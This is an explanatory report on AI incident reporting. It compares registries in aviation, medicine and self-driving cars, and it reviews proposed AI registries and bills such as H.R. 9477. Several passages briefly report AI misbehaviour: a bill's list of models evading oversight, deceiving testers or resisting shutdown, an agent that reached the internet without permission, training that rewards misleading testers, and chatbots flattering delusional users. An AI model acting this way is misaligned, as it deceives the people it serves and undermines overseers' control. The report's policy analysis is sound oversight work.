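All of these orders depend on somebody controlling the model. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI owns or rents, so a change there reaches every user. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer, copy it, remove its safety training or build it into another product. The developer doesn't have a list of all the copies and can't switch them off.

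The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system only means preventing further supply. An open-weight model can be withdrawn but not fully recalled. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded copies, and people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

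Stein and colleagues explain that many open-weight models run on cloud companies' servers, where a host still receives and processes usage data. An order to the main hosts could therefore stop much of the models' use within days. But people can also run the models on their own hardware. Authorities would find it difficult to warn these small, scattered hosts, and Stein and colleagues point out that it is also difficult to collect data from them at scale.

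How much harm cloud companies can prevent by correcting or removing an open-weight model depends on the danger. Suppose 90% of a model's use passes through five cloud companies. If the model gives the wrong dose of a medicine, those five can prevent most of the harm by correcting or removing it, and many of the remaining users would install a corrected version if they heard about it. If the model helps people make weapons or sexual images of children, the remaining users include those who most want to keep it.

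One safety advantage of downloaded copies is that they change only when their users change them. A hospital that has tested a version can keep using it, and no faulty update from the developer will reach its patients. But the hospital has to find out about newly discovered faults and correct them itself. For dangers that no later correction can contain, the only dependable time to act is before the developer publishes the files.

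## What do incident registries in aviation, medicine and road safety show?

Laws on reporting AI incidents are a few years old, but pilots, hospitals and drug companies have reported their own failures for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine do not rely solely on independent databases, whereas AI largely did until recently.

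### Seven choices

Wei and Heim describe each reporting system by seven choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning (preventing a repeat) or accountability (penalising or correcting whoever was responsible) |
| Who reports to whom | For example, users to a company, companies to a regulator, employees to a neutral agency, or the public to a private database |
| Type of event | Safety (the system harms people, property or the environment), rights (it violates someone's legal or human rights) or security (an outsider exploits it) |
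| How far the risk has materialised | A hazard, a hazard in a setting where it could do harm, a near miss, or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (the recipient protects the reporter's name) or anonymous (only the reporter knows it) |
| What follows a report | Sharing the information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action |

A reporting system's goal limits most of its other design choices. If the goal is learning, people have to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do when the body receiving the report can fine them. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. Accountability, however, requires names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals and suggest that a government wanting both may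 need to build separate systems.

Mandatory reporting systems usually cover only incidents that cause severe harm, which are a small share of the total. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

Voluntary systems can miss even severe harm. According to CSET, New York's mandatory system for reporting hospital incidents logged 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system was meant for deaths and severe harm, so its narrower scope probably explains part of the gap.

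The effect of a legal duty to report depends on how it is worded. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

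### Aviation: a near miss that only one airline heard about

In October 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

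NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA has run it since it opened in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that could punish them.

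Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They are mostly former or current aviation professionals, and they may phone the reporter to clarify details.
2. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it, without naming the reporter. NASA cannot order a correction.
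3. The analysts remove all identifying details, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, ASRS receives about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward 85% of them from their own reporting programmes. The processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports.

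Some of the resulting changes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. A much larger change was the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bans non-essential tasks and conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. According to NASA, ASRS contributed considerably to the rule.

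Nobody knows what share of their mistakes pilots report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft. When it exceeded 100,000 in 2023, NASA called the rise a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA's interpretation is reasonable because the system depends on trust, but the number could also rise because flying had become more dangerous.

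Incident registries can capture a high share of events that leave physical evidence. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the total.

Operators must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes but cannot regulate or fine anyone. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, which the transport secretary acted on immediately. It finished its investigation about a year after the crash.

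NTSB investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other near that airport 85 times in the three years before the collision. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. Collecting data on near misses did not help until someone with the authority to act analysed it.

Copying the rules of ASRS is not enough either. NASA runs a similar confidential system for railways, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 US rail companies had joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. The railway system receives about 4,000 reports a year, and its contract also costs about $3 million, or around $750 per report. Wei and Heim attribute the success of ASRS partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design.

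### Medicine: acting before anyone has proved the cause

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Drug companies have 15 days after learning of a serious reaction to report it if the product's label does not mention it. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, but only five working days if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through a programme called MedWatch. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, although many of these begin when a doctor or patient contacts the company.

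In recent years the FDA has received roughly two million reports a year about drugs and more than two million about devices. Even so, most drug reactions never reach a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. In studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was still 85%.

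Regulators can learn from such incomplete records by comparing proportions. Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports about a new drug, 50 of which mention liver failure. It also has a million reports about all other drugs, 10,000 of which mention liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Liver failure's share of reports is therefore five times as large for this drug as for the others. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the result passes a statistical test. If people report only 6% of each kind of reaction, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 5.

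However, people do not report all reactions equally often. A news story about the drug and liver failure could prompt many more reports and raise the ratio without any change in the drug. A drug for people with liver disease would also have a high ratio, even if it were harmless. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by five, or even that it causes liver failure. To find out, researchers need to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't.

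Officials sometimes have to act before that research is complete. In 1998 the US began vaccinating infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, the vaccine reporting system that the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so about 15 cases could have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination. But officials assumed that other cases had gone unreported, and early results from two studies suggested a risk. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

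### Automated vehicles: reporting every serious crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles with its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems that can steer and brake while a human stays alert.

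NHTSA originally required companies to report serious crashes within one day and file a fuller report after ten. It wanted early notice of crashes that might need immediate follow-up, while giving companies time to gather the details (NHTSA, 2021). It soon decided that one day was too strict for crashes that only set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the five-day deadline for these less serious crashes, which took effect in May 2023.

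NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules again in June 2025 to reduce what the agency called unnecessary burdens. The current deadlines are as follows.

| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report for this reason alone |
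| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

Companies must report a crash if the automation was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or if someone had tried to switch it on. They do not have to decide whether it caused the crash. The deadline starts when a company receives "notice", which can come from the car, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. NHTSA publishes most of what companies report. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series, compared with $1 million under California's AI law.

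The agency learned of far more crashes after the order. Between 2016 and 2021 it investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance, according to CSET, and between July 2021 and May 2023 it recorded 522 crashes of vehicles with various levels of automation. The figures are not directly comparable, because the agency does not investigate every crash it hears about and the number of automated vehicles was growing.

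It is unclear how many crashes are still missing from the record. Some cars transmit data after a crash, but the manufacturers of others may not learn of one unless the driver complains. Companies have also confused self-driving systems with driver assistance in their reports, and NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

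The order has also helped reveal faults that cause little damage. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis over 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo changed its software and in 2025 issued a recall covering 1,212 vehicles. Drivers seldom call the police about a broken gate, so without mandatory reports the agency would probably have heard about fewer of these collisions.

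But the order does not require companies to report a car that blocks an ambulance without causing a crash. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency can act on such behaviour, but it may have to learn about it from fire crews, police or the press.

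### What would work for chatbots

The crash order's definition of notice would also work well for chatbots. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report Adam Raine's death by 31 August 2025, five days after his parents sued, without admitting that ChatGPT had caused it. A regulator could then have asked for the conversations and checked whether other users had received similar replies. But the rule would not have helped in the months before the lawsuit. A serious crash leaves a damaged car and often witnesses, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that a user has died.

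The 30-second window is harder to adapt. A rule for chatbots could cover any suicide by someone who had discussed it with the chatbot in the previous 30 days. That would include many deaths in which the chatbot played no part, and it would miss a user who received six weeks of harmful advice but stopped talking to the chatbot more than 30 days before their death. It would also leave out dependence, which usually has no date to count back from.

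Drug regulators have more experience with harm that appears late and has several possible causes. Their methods could help with chatbots, because a regulator could look for unusual patterns without proving what happened to each user. However, these methods rely on comparing thousands of drugs, and only a few chatbots are widely used. If all of them flatter users who have delusions, no single chatbot will stand out. ChatGPT would also account for so many of the reports that there would be few others to compare it with.

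Comparing versions of the same chatbot may work better. If complaints about delusions rose from 2% to 8% of all complaints after an update, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even if most users never complained. This would require far more complaints than the FTC receives. It gets fewer than eight a month about ChatGPT, so one more complaint could change the monthly share by more than 12 percentage points. The reports would also have to identify the version, which users rarely know but the company could add from its logs.

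Doctors usually know which drugs a patient takes, and often the dose and starting date, but the notes in the Danish health records seldom mentioned chatbots. Doctors' reports would therefore contain little about chatbots unless doctors routinely asked patients about them.

The aviation model depends even more on people who see the problem themselves. A pilot who descends too early usually knows what happened and can protect their licence by reporting it. Nobody at a chatbot company reads most conversations, so the closest equivalents to pilots are the reviewers who see flagged chats and the engineers who investigate complaints. A confidential channel would give them somewhere to report a problem that their managers had dismissed. But they have no licence for a regulator to protect, and they risk losing their jobs by speaking up. Wei and Heim also note that labour unions help to run some of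 the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while the AI industry has almost no unions.

Users would supply many of the other reports, and they tend to contact the company they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. If people behave the same way with chatbots, a complaint about a companion app will usually go to the start-up that sells it, not to the developer of the underlying model or to a regulator.

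## What mandatory registries have been proposed?

None of the AI reporting laws described earlier creates a public record of individual incidents. Researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed some registries that would do so and others that would inform only the government. The proposals differ mainly in which events a company would have to report, and some would not require any reporting.

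### Three channels and a common form

CSET proposes one of the broadest designs, with three reporting channels. The law would require companies to report certain incidents. Companies and others could report anything else voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a separate channel that is easy to use. CSET calls the system "federated" because one national authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies could then adapt. For example, a health regulator could add a question about the medicine involved and a financial regulator one about the money lost, but both would still collect the same core information. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents and recommend changes.

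*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out what a mandatory report to such a system should contain. The main components are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Some of these facts will be missing when a company first reports, which is one reason Dixon and Frase also want an investigative agency.

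The OECD has published a more detailed form, which governments can use for mandatory or voluntary reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that covered important points the ten left out.

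Seven of the form's 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the product's name and the developer are optional, but a country that adopts the form can require more fields.

Submitters can choose one or more of six categories to describe how the AI system was linked to the incident. Three are direct: the system was the main cause, contributed to the incident or failed to act when it should have. The other three are indirect: someone misused the system or relied on it too much, a person made a mistake in building or using it, or it worked as intended but broke the law.

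### A sample report

Suppose a national pharmacy chain's app has a chatbot called Tansy, which runs on another company's model. On 3 March the developer updates the model, and Tansy starts telling customers to take twice the maximum dose of a common painkiller. By the time the chain corrects this on 7 March, 12,000 customers have received the advice. A hospital pharmacist has seen four patients with liver damage who followed the advice, and two of them still have Tansy's replies on their phones. The table shows how the pharmacist could fill in the OECD's form. Asterisks mark the mandatory fields.

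| Field | The pharmacist's entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Pharmacy chatbot doubles painkiller dose | |
| 2. Description* | Four patients took the dose Tansy recommended and suffered liver damage | |
| 3. Link to the incident* | Direct cause | Confirmation from an investigation |
| 4. Submitter* | Hospital pharmacist with partial knowledge of the incident | |
| 5. First known occurrence | 4 March, when the first patient took the dose | The first wrong answer, on 3 March (chain's logs) |
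| 6. Country | Ireland | |
| 7. Supporting material* | Screenshots from two patients, with their consent | |
| 8. System and version | Tansy | The model and its version (chain and developer) |
| 9. Developer and deployer | The pharmacy chain | The model's developer (chain) |
| 10. Severity* | Serious incident | |
| 11. Type of harm* | Physical | |
| 12. Amount of harm | Four injuries | Patients at other hospitals |
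| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | |
| 14. People affected | Consumers | |
| 15. Effects on human rights | None known | |
| 16. AI principles involved | Safety, robustness | |
| 17. Industry | Retail pharmacy | |
| 18. Business function | Customer service | |
| 19. Critical infrastructure | Healthcare | |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Narrow: one company | Other companies that use the model (developer) |
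| 21. Link to training data | Blank | Developer |
| 22. Link to the model | Blank | Developer |
| 23. Usage rights | Blank | Chain and developer |
| 24. Interaction of several AI systems | Blank | Chain and developer |
| 25. Task | Chatbot | |
| 26. Autonomy | None: it only gives advice | |
| 27. Action taken | Blank | The correction on 7 March (chain) |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | The patients' questions | The instructions and model version in use that day (chain and developer) |
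| 29. Additional information | The hospital has warned local doctors | |

The pharmacist can complete 17 fields and part of seven more, but has to leave five blank. The report is still valid because every mandatory field has an entry. But it does not identify the model or explain why the dose changed, so another company that uses the same model would not know to check its own chatbot. The chain could supply the date of the first wrong answer and the correction, but only the developer can say what the update changed, and neither knows how many customers fell ill.

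The pharmacist's choice of "direct cause" is also disputable. The OECD defines that category to include an erroneous output, which fits this event. But its example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, and Tansy's customers did something similar. Two honest submitters could classify the same event differently, and a company would have good reason to choose the indirect category.

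Even a complete form would omit three facts that a regulator needs: the number of people exposed (here 12,000), the date when somebody noticed the fault, and the date when the company found out. For exposure, it has only a rough scale of how widely the system is deployed. A regulator with 1,000 completed forms still couldn't calculate a rate of harm or measure how quickly companies responded. A country that adopts the form should add fields for all three facts and require companies to name the model and its version.

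### Which events should companies have to report?

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wants a national database with two tiers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. Caroline Jeanmarie, the non-profit's director of US AI governance, argues that a company that sees several similar incidents can look for a common cause.

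Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a sweeping mandate would burden companies and could produce little useful information. He would rather focus on "critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". Both he and Jeanmarie would limit mandatory reports to grave events, but Jeanmarie would base the requirement mostly on what happened, while Thierer would also consider what the model can do. A death after months of conversations with a chatbot would meet Jeanmarie's criteria but probably not Thierer's.

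They also disagree about lawsuits. Thierer warns that reporting could invite litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would have little chance of becoming law. Jeanmarie replies that a company that has learned from incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. Both are probably right in some cases, since the records would help a company that fixed its faults but hurt one that ignored them.

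GovAI starts from the existing laws in the EU and US states and recommends seven changes. Most respond directly to the incidents of 2026.

1. **Near misses.** Developers would have to report events such as OpenAI's early warnings.
2. **Training, evaluation and internal use.** The rules would cover incidents that models cause before release.
3. **Independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not require these now, and OpenAI chose its own outside advisers.
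4. **Attribution.** The victim of an agent should be able to trace it to its developer, as Hugging Face could not.
5. **Preserved data.** The rules would specify which records developers must keep. Hoefer notes that the October federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary.
6. **A trial of safe harbours**, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. **Follow-up.** Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, authorities would check that they did, and the whole industry would receive the lessons.

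The fourth and fifth changes also matter for chatbots. An investigator looking into Tansy would need to know which model produced the wrong dose and to see the conversations before anyone deleted them. The seven changes would do less to get chatbot harm reported, because none of them lowers the threshold of harm in the state laws.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that New York's RAISE Act focuses on the wrong part of the industry because it selects models by the cost and computing power of training them. Smaller models are becoming more capable, and developers of open-weight models cannot observe most incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

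Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and where it is deployed, and would collect reports from the whole supply chain. In the Tansy case, both the developer and the pharmacy chain would have to report. So would a start-up that sells a companion chatbot built on another company's model, although the state frontier laws exempt such start-ups. Matias and Zhang also say that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting cheaper and set strict rules on conflicts of interest. Investigators may also need better methods, because training can reward models for misleading the people who test them.

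### A voluntary hub, or security first

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that criticised SB 53's weak enforcement, has proposed a voluntary national hub. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto places it at NIST, the federal standards agency. Developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could report incidents and hazards, both as broadly defined by the OECD. NIST has no power to punish the companies, much as NASA has no power to punish pilots.

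*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) explains how the hub would attract reports. The form would accept a lot of information but require very little, and contributors could reveal their names only to the staff. Contributors who let the hub share anonymised versions of their reports could see other people's reports early or in more detail. Employees would have legal protection against retaliation. Staff could follow up credible threats and alert other agencies, and the public would see some of the data. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year, several times as much as NASA's contract for aviation reports.

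The hub would accept reports of harms that develop slowly, such as dependence, which most of the mandatory proposals leave out. But few people complain to the FTC about chatbots, and a new hub would need to be much better known to attract more reports.

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Records of harm expose companies to lawsuits, and that risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. Security data is less contentious. Governments have collected reports of software weaknesses for decades, and companies generally accept that they benefit too. Once a government has the staff and experience, it could extend the system to other harms.

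The plan is politically realistic, but its first stage would miss most of the harm that people attribute to chatbots. Judging by their descriptions, none of the 11 chatbot cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July was a security incident. McGregor wants governments to label a security-only collection clearly as security data, which would at least keep people from mistaking it for a record of all harm.

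### Two House bills from June 2026

Two bills with similar names reached the US House of Representatives within a week of each other, but only one would require companies to report.

The mandatory one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have seven days to report an event, counted from when they know or reasonably believe that it has happened. Reportable events include:

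- a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive its testers, resist being shut down or gain unauthorised access to other systems
- theft of a model's weights, or a credible attempt at it
- capabilities that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a model showing, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for security or safety
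- a near miss that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming a serious danger
- anything else the department adds by regulation because it relates to serious harm to security or public safety.

The near misses in Moran's bill resemble those in the AI Incident Database, which also normally excludes cases where the system's own safeguards worked. The bill partly exempts behaviour that a test was designed to produce. Even so, if it had been law and covered OpenAI, the company would probably have had to report the agent that reached the internet without permission in late May. The department would have heard about it roughly five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

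Developers could send an incomplete first report and add details later. The department would have to pass urgent reports to congressional leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours, and other reports within 30 days. It could demand records and impose fines of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The public would not see the reports, because the bill exempts them from federal, state and local disclosure laws.

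The Moran bill also gives companies strong legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the company, except to enforce the reporting duty. People could still use the underlying facts if they found them another way. For example, if a report said that engineers had known about a fault, a family suing over a death could not cite the report in court, but its lawyers could still demand the engineers' emails. Agencies could use reports to prevent a risk to public safety, though the bill doesn't explain how they would do that without regulating the company.

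Moran said the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly" and described it to Reuters as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

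The bill with voluntary reporting is H.R. 9333, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June by Democrats Deborah Ross and Don Beyer and Republican Jeff Hurd. Ross offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), under which NIST would create a national database of AI "flaws" or have a university or research institution do so. It defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

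For incidents, NIST would only bring experts together to agree on definitions and consider whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. The database could therefore list a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions as a flaw, but it would not have a separate record of a resulting death. McGregor welcomes the bill's voluntary start and its attention to definitions.

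### Broader bills in Congress

Incident reporting is also part of a larger bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The July version combined reporting with transparency rules, independent audits, emergency powers and limits on state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. PYMNTS reports that Moran argued his bill was more targeted than that draft and might therefore pass sooner.

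*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two rival proposals that had appeared by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

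Such a regulator would be an obvious place to send incident reports. Reports would still be needed after pre-release checks, because dependence that develops over months of use is hard to detect in a test. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still require more reporting.

None of these bills is law. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

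### Britain, Canada and Australia

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the UK government to begin with its own systems. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane recommends three steps. Public bodies would report failures of the AI they use, such as a system wrongly stopping somebody's benefits. Regulators and outside experts would identify the most worrying gaps. The technology department would then build a team to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database that starts with the most urgent gap. Shaffer Shane says the government might otherwise learn only from the news about failures of some products, including AI companions, tutors and therapists.

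Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required reporting of harm, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has since shifted the pressure there to police referrals. Australia is planning an AI regulator after the Medicare breach.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | What others can see |
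|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Companies must; anyone may | Incidents set by regulation; others voluntarily | A government agency or other independent body | Lessons from investigations |
| OECD form (Perset and colleagues) | Anyone | Incidents and hazards | National authorities or the OECD's monitor | Entries in the monitor |
| The Future Society | Companies | Deaths and other grave events; near misses voluntarily | US government | A database that companies can learn from |
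| GovAI | Frontier developers | Incidents and near misses, including before release | Existing EU and state authorities | Lessons for the industry |
| Matias and Zhang | The whole supply chain | Incidents, with risk judged by autonomy, tools and setting | New York State | Depends on standards that do not exist yet |
| Voluntary hub (Croxton and colleagues) | Anyone who chooses to | Incidents and hazards | NIST | Some data, in less detail than the government sees |
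| McGregor | Depends on the government | Security incidents first | Governments | Data labelled as security incidents |
| H.R. 9477 | Developers that Commerce selects | Dangerous behaviour, capabilities and near misses | Department of Commerce | Congressional leaders are told; the public sees nothing |
| H.R. 9333 | Anyone who chooses to | Flaws | NIST or a research partner | NIST would help set the rules |

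These designs differ in whether they would cover the three invented chatbot cases used earlier to compare the laws: the suicide, the attack and the faulty update. Only The Future Society's list clearly covers all three, because each involves a death, although a company could still dispute the chatbot's role. CSET's design would cover them if the regulations did. The voluntary hub would accept all three if somebody chose to report them.

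Moran's bill as written would not cover any of the three, since its categories concern dangerous capabilities and models that escape control. Its last category, however, would let the Department of Commerce add deaths linked to a chatbot without a new law, if it treated them as a matter of public safety. The seven-day deadline would then start when the developer reasonably believed that its chatbot had contributed to a death, which could be long before a family filed a lawsuit.

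## Could a mandatory registry work?

If a law required companies to report deaths and injuries linked to their chatbots, someone would have to read the reports, interpret them and protect the people they describe. Critics doubt this is practical for products with more than a billion users. A registry of every worrying conversation would fail. A registry that collected individual reports of grave harm, and statistics about everything else, would have a much better chance of working, though it would still miss a great deal.

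### How many reports would arrive?

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gives an idea of the scale. With about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, that came to roughly 1.3 million people a week. A year later OpenAI put the number of weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief based on a Bloomberg report. If the share has stayed the same:

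0.15% × 1.2 billion = 1.8 million people a week

Both inputs are uncertain. The share is more than a year old, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted as more than one user.

Many of these people presumably get a suitable reply. If a law required a report about each person anyway, the registry would receive almost as many reports in a week as the FDA receives about drugs in a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 300,000 hours a week, the work of 7,500 full-time staff.

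The table compares this with three lighter duties. It assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at roughly the world average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, which would mean 108,000 deaths a year. It also assumes that OpenAI learns of a possible link to the chatbot in 1% of those deaths (1,080) and in four times as many serious injuries (4,320), for a total of 5,400 cases a year. The 1%, the number of injuries, the 50 companies and the reading times are invented.

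| What companies must send | Items a week | Time for each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1.8 million | 10 minutes | 7,500 |
| A report on each death or serious injury with a possible link to the chatbot | About 104 | 10 hours | 26 |
| Conversations from a random 0.1% of the users with explicit signs | 1,800 | 10 minutes | About 8 |
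| Quarterly statistics from 50 companies | About 4 | 16 hours | About 2 |

If the true figure is 10% rather than 1%, the registry would receive 54,000 reports of death and injury a year and need 260 people to read them. That would be a large office, but drug regulators handle far more reports.

Sampling works well for common failures. If the chatbot gives an undesired reply in 8% of 1,800 sampled conversations, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,800), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within 1.3 points of the true rate. A rise from 8% to 12% would show up within a week if reviewers judged the replies consistently. But a fault that affects one conversation in a million, as the bank's wrong deadline might, would almost certainly not be in the sample.

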